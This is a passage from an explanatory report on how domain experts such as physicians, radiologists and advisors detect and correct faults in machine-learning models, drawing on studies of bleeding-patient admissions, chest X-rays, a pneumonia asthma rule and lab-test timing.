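# Domain Experts as a Check on Machine Learning in Clinical, Hiring and Humanitarian Work

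## What does it mean for an expert to correct a model?

A domain expert corrects a model by changing what it learns or what people do with its output. The expert is someone with training and experience in the work the model is used for, such as a radiologist, a recruiter or a food-security analyst. In machine learning, a model is a rule that a computer derives from examples, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. Hospitals use models to read X-rays and to warn when patients are getting worse, employers use them to sort job applicants, and aid agencies use them to forecast hunger and displacement.

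People have long disagreed about how much of this correction a model needs. The builders of rule-based "expert systems" tried to put experts' knowledge into machine-readable form, but much of it was hard to write down. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observe in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* that machine learning revived the hope of skipping this step, because if the computer can infer how inputs map to outputs, nobody has to explain how the expert thinks. Medical regulators lean toward more expert involvement. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, calls for expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life.

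### How developers build a supervised model

A supervised model learns from past cases that come with answers. For example, a hospital might want to predict which ward patients will need intensive care within a day. The developers first choose variables, the facts about each patient that the model will receive, such as age, heart rate and blood results. They then give each past patient a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. Here the label is whether the patient was moved to intensive care within 24 hours.

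The computer then fits the model by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a measure of error, called the loss function, on one part of the labelled data. The developers test the fitted model on the remaining part, whose labels were not used in fitting. If the test goes well, they deploy the model, and a nurse on the ward starts to see its scores.

Ground truth is the full set of labels treated as correct in training and testing, and somebody has to choose it. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) gives the options for a cancer model. Biopsy results are the most reliable labels, but most patients never have a biopsy. The diagnosis in the patient's record is cheap to get. A panel of physicians can also vote on each case, which takes time and money. In hiring, a "good candidate" might mean someone who passed every interview or someone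 who did the job well for years afterwards, and a model trained on one definition may predict the other poorly.

Where the test cases come from matters too. Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the same hospital. External validation, the harder test, uses data from another place or period. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) work through the case of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

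### What an AUC does and does not measure

ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on those 894 women. AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0, according to Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers.

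Six patients from the invented hospital are enough to compute one.

| Patient | Model's score | Recorded label: moved to intensive care? | Physician's review: needed intensive care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes | no |
| C | 0.6 | no | no |
| D | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.3 | no | yes |
| F | 0.1 | no | no |

The recorded labels mark patients A, B and D as positive and C, E and F as negative, which gives nine pairs of one positive and one negative patient. The model ranks the positive patient higher in eight of these pairs, but it ranks D below C. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, a score many vendors would advertise.

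A physician then reviews the notes. Patient B went to intensive care for routine observation after an operation and was never in danger. Patient E deteriorated but wasn't transferred because no bed was free. With those two labels corrected, the positive patients are A, D and E, and the model orders only five of the nine pairs correctly. The AUC falls to 0.56, close to chance, although the model's scores haven't changed. The original 0.89 measured how well the model predicted transfers, but the hospital had wanted to know who needed care.

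A high AUC therefore shows only that a model's scores agree with the labels. Because the AUC is calculated from the labels, it can't reveal errors in them. It also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. They hold that no AUC value makes a model "useful", because the AUC doesn't weigh one kind of error against another.

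Weighing errors requires a decision threshold, the probability at which people act, and setting it is a medical judgment. Many clinicians set the ADNEX threshold at 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries named values from 5 to 40 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while 40 per cent means accepting up to three for every two necessary ones.

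### Where an expert can step in

Experts seldom alter a model directly, so a developer has to turn their feedback into a change. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (2022) classifies both the feedback and the changes. The feedback may concern a single case ("this patient's label is wrong") or the whole field ("risk should never fall as kidney function worsens"). The developer can respond by editing the data, rewriting the loss function so that training penalises the fault, or changing the model itself. Experts have five main opportunities to give feedback over the life of a system, each illustrated below with an invented example.

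Before developers fit a model, an expert can suggest variables they would not have thought of or reject misleading ones. For example, a food-security analyst might ask the team to add the number of families selling their breeding animals, because these sales begin before families eat less. This number is a process variable, which describes a step in how an outcome, or the record of it, comes about. Other examples are the ordering of a test, the intubation of a patient, and the shortage of beds in the table above. People close to the work know these steps, which often can't be seen in a spreadsheet.

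Some evidence suggests that naming variables helps. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes people competing on specialised data-science problems with AI agents. Some improved their models' performance by adding business rules, such as thresholds for credit risk. One team that attempted seventeen challenges concluded that variables built from knowledge of the field consistently outperformed blind automation. These are participants' own accounts of working with the agents of early 2026, so they are better evidence that the practice can work than of how much it helps today.

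An expert can also question labels, as the physician did with patients B and E. Similarly, an infection specialist might notice that every untested patient is labeled "not infected" in the data.

After a model is fitted, an expert can inspect what it has learned, provided it is simple enough to read or comes with a usable explanation. For example, a nurse reviewing a model that predicts falls might find that raised bed rails increase the predicted risk. Staff raise the rails for patients who already seem unsteady, so the association reflects their judgment rather than a cause of falling, and it is not a reason to lower the rails.

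Once the model is running, an expert can override it by making a decision that departs from its recommendation. For example, a pharmacist might order monitoring for a patient the model rates at low risk of bleeding, because the pharmacist knows the patient took a relative's blood thinner that morning. The pharmacist is using side information, meaning information the expert uses that is absent from the model's inputs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use the term for cases such as when a physician can examine a patient and the model has only the X-ray.

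Last, an expert can judge the whole system in use. A recruiter might notice after three months that the shortlists never contain anyone returning from parental leave. No single shortlist was obviously wrong, and only someone who expected to see such people would notice the pattern. Some companies openly rely on people to notice such problems. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a practitioner who says, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." It also describes teams that write experts' knowledge into automatic checks, such as the allowed range for a variable or the share of cases a model should flag.

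Experts and developers may disagree about whether a system works, and both can be right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that technical teams may judge correctness by statistics over a whole population, while people from the field may look at whether individual outcomes cross a threshold that matters in practice. The review adds that constant expert checking is expensive and tiring, and that reviewers disagree about what counts as correct.

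### Know-what and know-how

These openings let experts contribute different kinds of knowledge. Know-what is the conclusion an expert states, such as "malignant", "hire" or "crisis". Know-how is the practice by which the expert reaches it, such as comparing this scan with last year's, asking a colleague, or ordering another test because something feels off. The distinction goes back to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi, who separated what people can state from skill they cannot fully put into words. Lebovitz and colleagues applied it to machine learning in a study of managers testing AI tools in an American radiology department.

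A label records what an expert concluded but not the know-how behind it. When a radiologist marks a scan "malignant", the label leaves out their reasons, their doubts and any second look they took. Experts pass on some of their know-how when they name a process variable or explain why a learned rule is absurd, and they use it when they override a model.

Developers have mostly asked experts for labels. Díaz and Smith (2023), in *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development*, reviewed 96 publications in which experts or non-experts helped to build a system. In 25 of them, experts annotated data or were recorded themselves. Experts helped decide what the system should do or how the algorithm should perform in only two. In 38, there were no explicit criteria for choosing the people involved, so it is hard to say what "expert" meant there. Labels are convenient because developers can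 use them directly to fit a model. However, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) notes that fixed expert-made datasets take a lot of the experts' time and adapt poorly when the working setting changes.

Tools that let people contribute to model building also support some stages more than others. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) examined 184 papers on interactive charts for steering model building. Support was concentrated at the evaluation stage, when a model already exists, with less for preparing data. The most common action was tuning a model's technical settings (39 workflows, compared with 28 for changing variables). The survey counts all kinds of human knowledge, including developers', so it probably overstates the opportunities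 domain experts have to contribute.

Experts are expected to do more in medicine, at least on paper. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, gives clinicians a part in selecting variables, labelling, checking clinical relevance and monitoring the product after release. It also warns that clinicians may rely on a model too much or dismiss it.

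### Stakes

A decision is safety-critical in the strict sense when a mistake can directly lead to death or serious injury. Clinical decisions meet this definition, and so do famine decisions, because people may die if food arrives two months late. Hiring decisions are high-stakes but not safety-critical, since a bad hiring model can deprive people of their livelihoods and shut out whole groups but rarely causes deaths. This report includes hiring because there is unusually detailed evidence on the exclusion of experts there, from a field study that followed developers as they tried to build a hiring system without human-resources staff.

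### What would show that leaving experts out changed a result

Showing that experts correct a model requires comparing what happened without them to what would have happened with them. Experts can know something the model doesn't without changing the decision. Suppose doctors treat a disease once its probability passes 50 per cent. The model puts a patient at 20 per cent, and a radiologist's reading raises that to 45. The reading adds information, but the patient still goes untreated. If the threshold were 30 per cent, the same reading would have led to treatment.

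Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that an expert's signal is worth something to a decision only if it can move the probability across a threshold where a different action becomes best. They also measured how often this happens, using five radiologists, 500 chest X-rays and an existing model. When false alarms and misses were weighted equally, radiologists' readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48 across 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. They then kept the same readings but weighted false alarms five times as heavily as misses, which moved the threshold to five-sixths. In the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, an average of 97.4 per cent of readings now had no estimated effect on the best action. One weakness is that the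 "correct" answer for each image was the majority vote of the other four radiologists, so even this test rests on expert opinion.

The kinds of evidence for a changed result differ mainly in how well they rule out other explanations. From strongest to weakest:

1. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or sites by lot, for instance to wards where staff may override the model and wards where they may not. The groups then differ only by chance. Trials suit overrides better than the earlier openings, because a trial of expert-chosen variables would require building the same system twice.
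2. In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control divides the population. University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025) recommends the method where a randomised trial would be difficult. A software fault that disabled the override button in half of a chain's clinics would serve. The worry is that those clinics differed from the rest to begin with.
3. A before-and-after comparison follows one organisation across a change, such as the month it dropped expert review. Anything else that changed that month, a new manager or a flu season, could explain the difference.
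4. In field observation, a researcher watches the work for months. This gives the best view of how an expert's remark altered a model, or why nobody listened, but usually there is no second site where things went the other way.
5. A later reconstruction pieces the story together from documents, interviews and old data. Hindsight makes the missing expert's warning look more obvious than it was, and people investigate failures far more often than systems that did fine without experts.

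Rerunning old data without the experts' variables is a clean comparison that takes little effort. But the result is usually given as a change in AUC, which again measures agreement with the labels, and no patient or applicant was treated differently. The same ranking applies to claims that experts made a result worse. Showing that a physician changed an outcome by overriding a correct warning takes the same kind of comparison.

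## When does an expert know something the data does not contain?

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which any sensible person would ignore a good formula's prediction. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and temperament gives a 90 per cent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor says that the professor broke a leg this morning.

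The formula has no entry for broken legs because they are rare. Adding one might not help, since a computer can't estimate the effect of something that appears at most once in its past cases. Meehl did not mean the example as a general excuse for overruling formulas, which usually did at least as well as trained clinicians in the comparisons he had collected. A broken leg is a better reason to depart from a formula than most that people give, because it is easy to confirm and everyone agrees on what it does to a person's plans.

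The doctor's news is an example of side information, which is common in hospitals. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, point out that the standard risk score for patients bleeding in the gut omits blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, particularly if the patient has seldom seen a doctor, but an emergency physician can ask. A hospital needs some way to tell whether a physician who overrules the score has asked or is acting on a hunch, because the two look the same from outside.

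### A less accurate expert can still add information

Comparing the physician's error rate with the score's seems the natural way to do this, but it can give the wrong answer. Alur and colleagues describe the situation with three ingredients. The outcome Y depends on X, the recorded facts that a model can use, on U, the facts that nobody recorded, and on chance:

Y = f(X, U) + noise

The expert's forecast also depends on X and U, and includes some noise of its own because experts are inconsistent. The model gets only X. If U affects the outcome and the expert's forecast reflects U, the expert adds information that no model trained only on X could supply.

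In their invented example, the outcome is X plus U plus noise. X falls anywhere between −2 and 2, U falls anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The model has only X, so the best it can do is predict X. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from the missing U. The expert sees both X and U but counts each as plus one or minus one, whatever its size, and is also erratic, so the expert's error is 2.67, twice the model's.

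Those poor forecasts still contain some information about U. A statistician could take each forecast, remove the part that X explains, and add a quarter of what remains to the model's prediction. The error would then fall from 1.33 to about 1.21. An organisation that compared the two error rates and kept only the model would miss this improvement.

### Shuffling the expert's decisions

To detect such a trace in real data, where U is missing by definition, Alur and colleagues devised a procedure called ExpertTest. It rests on a simple observation. If a physician uses nothing but the record, two patients with identical records are interchangeable. When the physician admits one and sends the other home, only chance decides which, so exchanging the two decisions should do no harm on average. The test has four steps:

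1. Pair cases whose recorded X is identical or nearly so.
2. Count the expert's errors in these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the expert's two decisions, leaving the patients and their outcomes as they were. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones, with a tie counting half the time. That share is, very nearly, the p-value, the probability that an expert with no knowledge beyond X would do this well by luck.

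Many pairs don't affect the result, because swapping the decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged if both patients had the same outcome or the physician made the same decision for both. Suppose outcomes and decisions both differ in ten pairs, and in all ten the physician admitted the patient who later needed urgent treatment. A shuffle matches that record only if all ten coins come up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the physician is right in eight of the ten, a shuffle does at least as well with a probability of 56 in 1,024, or 5.5 per cent.

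In the invented example above, the test detected the expert's hidden knowledge in 94 per cent of simulated datasets, even though the expert's error was double the model's. The test is less sensitive with small samples. In a further simulation with 25 pairs, an expert had to get about three-quarters of them right for the test to succeed 80 per cent of the time. With 150 pairs, getting 60 per cent right was enough. If a hospital runs the test on a few dozen pairs and finds nothing, its physicians may still know something the data does not contain.

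### Emergency physicians and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding (sudden bleeding in the gut). The patients came to three hospitals in one American academic health system between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each patient.

Physicians can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine characteristics: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools. Guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated admission as a forecast of an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or discharge followed by readmission within 30 days.

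On accuracy alone, the score did better than the physicians. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for the physicians. The physicians admitted 86 per cent of patients, but only about 42 per cent of patients had a bad outcome. They admitted 99 per cent of the patients who did badly and sent home 24 per cent of those who did not. The rule would have admitted 98 per cent of the first group and sent home 33 per cent of the second.

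The researchers then paired patients on the nine characteristics and shuffled the admission decisions 1,000 times. In the table, a pair counts as "right" or "wrong" only if the two patients differed in both admission decision and outcome.

| Pairs | Physicians right | Physicians wrong | p-value | Pairs not identical on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 | none |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | none |
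| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 | none |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 | none |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 | 265 |

In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on nine characteristics, the two patients differed in both the physicians' decision and the outcome. The physicians were right in 42 of these pairs and wrong in two. Luck is a very poor explanation for that. If the outcomes are sound, no model restricted to those nine characteristics could reproduce what the physicians knew. But the evidence comes only from these 44 pairs, so it doesn't show how many admissions the extra knowledge changed.

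The physicians' advantage may have come only from seeing exact figures for haemoglobin and three other measurements, which the score sorts into bands. The researchers therefore paired patients again on the exact figures. In 1,000 pairs, the physicians were right 36 times and wrong six times, again with a p-value below 0.001.

However, the test is strictly valid only for identical pairs, and no two patients had exactly the same figures. If one patient's haemoglobin is slightly lower, a physician who uses only the record has a reason to admit that patient, so the choice is no longer equivalent to a fair coin toss. Alur and colleagues prove that the risk of a false alarm can rise by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of pairs and ε is the furthest that the true odds in any pair depart from one half. Over 100 pairs, even an ε of 0.001 can add 9.5 percentage points to the usual 5 per cent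 risk. In a simulation of 500 cases where the expert knew nothing beyond X, using all 250 possible pairs produced a false alarm every time. This problem doesn't affect the table's first four rows, where every pair was identical, but it makes the last row less trustworthy.

The definition of Y is a more serious worry. The researchers could see readmissions only within the same health system, so a patient who went home, bled again and went to another hospital counts as a correct discharge. The data may also have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. A patient in a hospital bed may have an urgent procedure within hours, while a patient at home enters the data only by dying or coming back. Admission could therefore make a bad outcome more likely to be recorded, and the physicians would seem to have foreseen it. The researchers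 answer that a gut specialist, rather than the emergency physician, typically decides on the procedure, and that readmissions reveal many mistaken discharges. This reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The choice of Y also affects the comparison of accuracy. A physician might admit a frail patient who lives alone, for reasons that have little to do with the three listed outcomes, and that admission would count as an error in the study. The choice puts the score at a disadvantage too, because its designers meant it to predict blood transfusions as well, and Y leaves them out.

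### Patients whom no available model can tell apart

Grouping patients with identical records can leave only a few in each group. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine characteristics and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Groups that small can show that physicians know something on average, but not which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. The method fails altogether with X-rays, because no two images are the same.

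In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues replace identical cases with algorithmically indistinguishable ones. Developers choose a set of models they could realistically use, such as eight existing programs or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group of patients is algorithmically indistinguishable if none of these models can predict who within the group will have the outcome. Formally, the covariance between each model's predictions and the outcome Y within the group must be at most a small number α. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

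The developers then use the expert's judgment only within such groups. In each group, they fit a straight line relating the outcome to that judgment. Where the judgment is unrelated to the outcome, the line is flat and the judgment does not affect the prediction.

For example, a group might contain 100 patients, 50 of them ill, whom no available model can tell apart. The best model then gives everyone a 0.5 probability of being ill, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A physician correctly identifies 40 of the 50 ill patients and 40 of the 50 healthy ones. A line fitted to the physician's judgments gives a probability of 0.8 to patients the physician calls ill and 0.2 to the others, which reduces the error to 0.16. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any available model is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome, less 2α. Here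 the covariance is 0.15, and α is zero because no model can tell the patients apart, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.09, the same as the actual improvement.

They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all 500 images, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models marked the same 148 images as atelectasis, and the radiologists could make distinctions within this group that the models could not. The published rates correspond to 106 images with atelectasis and 42 without, which gives the following counts.

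| | Healthy images correctly cleared (of 42) | Cases of atelectasis missed (of 106) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

The study scores performance by correlation with the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero, so all three radiologists beat all eight models. The radiologists compare less well on the number of correct answers. If a hospital had replaced the models' answers with a radiologist's, it would have got one more image right or nine more wrong.

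The radiologists' opinions are more useful for adjusting a probability than for replacing an answer. Atelectasis was present in 72 per cent of the group, in 79 per cent of cases where radiologist 1 saw it, and in 49 per cent of cases where radiologist 1 called the image clear. That opinion changes a patient's care only if doctors' threshold for acting lies between 49 and 79 per cent. This fits the finding of Shah and colleagues that information can improve a prediction without improving the decision. When they weighted a missed disease five times as heavily as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold for acting to a probability of one-sixth, the correlation between how much a reading improved the prediction and how much it improved the decision averaged −0.05 across pairings of a radiologist with a condition.

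The X-ray study found a similar pattern for pleural effusion and consolidation, but had too little data to tell for the remaining two conditions. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the human readers.

Alur and colleagues also regrouped the bleeding patients, using all decision trees with up to three levels of questions as their models. This produced seven groups instead of 669. Physicians' decisions still tended to track outcomes within the groups, so small trees could not replace what the physicians knew. But on 724 patients set aside for testing, adding the physicians' judgment lowered the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was concentrated in certain patients, which supports using rules that send only some cases to a physician. One such rule sent a single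 group to physicians and automated 86 per cent of decisions. It reduced needless admissions but caught only 97.4 per cent of bad outcomes, below the 99 per cent standard in guidelines.

### When the expert's action changes the outcome

All of these results assume that the expert forecasts an outcome without affecting it. That is reasonable for reading an X-ray, but much expert work aims to prevent the predicted outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to such work with data from Georgia State University, where advisors met students and also received computer alerts about those at risk of failing.

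They call an action expert if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm did not have, and it helps because of that choice. For example, one advisor learned that a student could not walk far because of a medical condition, and the two worked out a timetable with classrooms close together. The student could then earn good grades. A timetable that helps everybody equally would not meet the conditions.

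Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar records and swapped the advisors' actions within pairs. Of twenty types of action, five were linked to later grades or re-enrolment in a way that could not be explained from the records. These five made up 67 per cent of all the advisors' actions. Three of the five were associated with worse outcomes. Either these actions did harm, or the advisors had spotted that students were in trouble when this was not apparent from their records. The researchers prove that no analysis of records, actions and outcomes alone can settle whether an action was expert by their definition. They therefore turned to the advisors' meeting notes, which mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

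The notes make the kinder explanation more plausible, but the statistical evidence is thin. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values for all five actions were between 0.039 and 0.05. One of the actions, recommending a timetable, may simply be more common for students who already plan to return and ask for one. X also contained only facts from the time of enrolment, such as school grades and entrance scores, plus the current semester. An advisor who looked up last term's marks would therefore appear to have hidden knowledge, even though a computer could have read the same marks.

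### What a better-informed model could absorb

Every result of this kind applies only to the data the experts were tested against. The bleeding study shows that physicians knew more than nine characteristics could convey. If the hospital adds blood thinner use as a tenth, a physician who asks about it loses that advantage. A model that also uses scans and written notes could capture much more of what physicians know, so a physician who passes the test against the nine characteristics might fail it against the full record.

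Notes are hard to classify, though, because they exist only if somebody examined the patient and wrote down what seemed to matter. A model that learns about the blood thinner from a physician's note still depends on the physician who asked, and if the hospital stops having physicians ask, it loses the note. Alur and colleagues treat free-form clinical notes as a kind of expert feedback, which developers can combine with a model's predictions. The analyst must therefore choose whether to count notes as part of X or as part of the expert's contribution, and that choice can make the same physician look redundant or indispensable.

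The reason a model lacks an expert's knowledge or skill also matters. The radiologists in the X-ray study saw the same images as the models and had no side information. They had a skill that the eight models had not acquired from 224,316 training images. A stronger model might acquire that skill, and the group of 148 would then shrink. But no model can learn from a fact that was never recorded, such as the professor's broken leg on the morning it happened.

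Some organisations deliberately leave information out of an algorithm's data. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the agency gave its algorithm a family's history but no explicit information about the current concerns, which only the caseworkers saw. Workers and algorithm together did better than either alone, a result called complementarity, and the researchers think this division of information may have contributed to it. The division also made the algorithm easier to build and reminded workers that their own diligence still mattered. The researchers argue that where the law leaves the final decision to a person, that person needs to be better than the algorithm at some part of the job, so giving the algorithm more data is not always an improvement.

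## How can clinicians' disagreement with a model expose faulty data?

In a mid-1990s project, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma.

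Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, yet the rule that it lowered the risk of death described the data correctly. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment was effective enough that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. The model's inputs included asthma but not the intensive care these patients received. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their death rate.

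### Who noticed the asthma rule

The researchers noticed the asthma rule before the doctors did. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that nobody needed medical training to find it odd. When the researchers asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting, the doctors thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. They attributed it to faster and more aggressive treatment, and added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

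This explanation is plausible, but it came from the doctors' experience, not from a comparison of treated and untreated patients. Data on another illness suggest it may be incomplete. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, which covers people with severe sepsis, 21.6 per cent of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4 per cent of the 2,327 without asthma. All of them were in intensive care, so admission alone can't explain the gap, although staff may have admitted people with asthma earlier in their illness.

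The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a single weight. The team nevertheless judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But because nobody could read the network, the team couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear low-risk in the data. The logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could see the weight and change it.

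No hospital ever used the network to send patients home, so the case shows a danger that people noticed in time rather than a measured harm. The account is also a participant's recollection, told many years later.

### Correcting the model by hand

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and fitted a more flexible model that people can still read. The model adds up a separate score for each variable, plus scores for a few pairs of variables:

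log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood urea) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can view on a screen. The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert can delete the asthma score or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 for logistic regression.

For example, suppose a patient's other scores add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. An asthma score of −0.5 would lower the risk to about 6 per cent, and a redrawn score of +0.5 would raise it to about 15 per cent. Choosing the +0.5 is difficult because the data contain few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment, so the number has to come from a doctor's judgment. The usual test can't confirm it either. The test patients with asthma also received good care, so the corrected model will tend to predict their deaths less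 accurately than the faulty one.

Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data is not a safe remedy either. He prefers to keep such variables and edit what the model learns from them. A model trained without the asthma variable could learn much of the same pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 variables, and the error would then be harder to find.

Reading the curves also revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got care earlier. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently staff had treated every rate in that range as normal, and the dataset stored those rates as zero.

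Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used to decide. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the model to count asthma as lowering the risk of death, because patients with asthma will keep getting good treatment. The same prediction is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that treatment.

### Records of what doctors suspected

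The pneumonia data also stored blood urea as zero when nobody had measured it or when staff assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for someone they judge to be well.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong such traces are. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 to check who was still alive three years later. For example, an abnormal white blood cell count can indicate infection, leukaemia or other disease, so patients with normal counts should do better. But when the researchers also considered when the test was done, the order reversed.

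| When staff ordered the count | Result | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them. The hour and the interval between tests are process variables, and they reflect worries the doctor may not have written down.

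The pattern held well beyond white cell counts. Agniel and colleagues compared timing with results for 174 laboratory tests where timing, results or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of them (68 per cent). For 233 of 272 tests, having the test on record was linked to survival. Most of these were linked to a higher chance of death, but 22, including the cholesterol tests done at routine check-ups, were linked to a lower one.

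The researchers kept their models simple, so the 68 per cent doesn't mean that timing would beat a full set of results. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. Still, timing carries real information about patients, and developers who discard it as noise lose what doctors knew. But a model that relies on timing depends on one hospital's habits. If the hospital started drawing everyone's blood at 4 am, the hour would no longer indicate who was sick. Developers still face this problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion among its sources of bias and measures how much the testing pattern contributes to its predictions.

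### Asking clinicians to rate a model's rules

The asthma rule came to light because it was absurd enough for a computer scientist to notice. Subtler faults need a clinician's eye, but no clinician can check tens of thousands of patient records. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, devised a way to direct clinicians' attention. They used MIMIC-II, a public dataset from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital, with 24,508 cases from 2001 to 2008. The task was to predict death in hospital from 17 variables, and the method has six steps:

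1. A computer fits boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a patient, and each new tree concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong.
2. Every path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". A patient either fits the rule or doesn't.
3. A sparse regression called LASSO gives each rule a weight. It charges a price for every weight that differs from zero, so most rules drop out. Here about 2,000 rules shrank to 126.
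4. Clinicians rate each rule. They see the typical values for the patients who fit it, next to those for all patients, and say on a five-point scale whether the group's risk of death is higher or lower than average. They don't see how many in the group died.
5. The researchers rank the rules twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by actual mortality, and take the difference between the two ranks.
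6. They refit the model so that rules with a large difference count for less, or they drop those rules altogether.

Fifteen clinicians rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average. Their ratings mostly agreed with the data, since a larger share of patients had died in the groups they judged riskier.

The refitting in step 6 can also take account of disagreement among the clinicians themselves. In one version, the computer chooses the weights c that minimise

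prediction error + λ × Σ (|D| / S) × |c|

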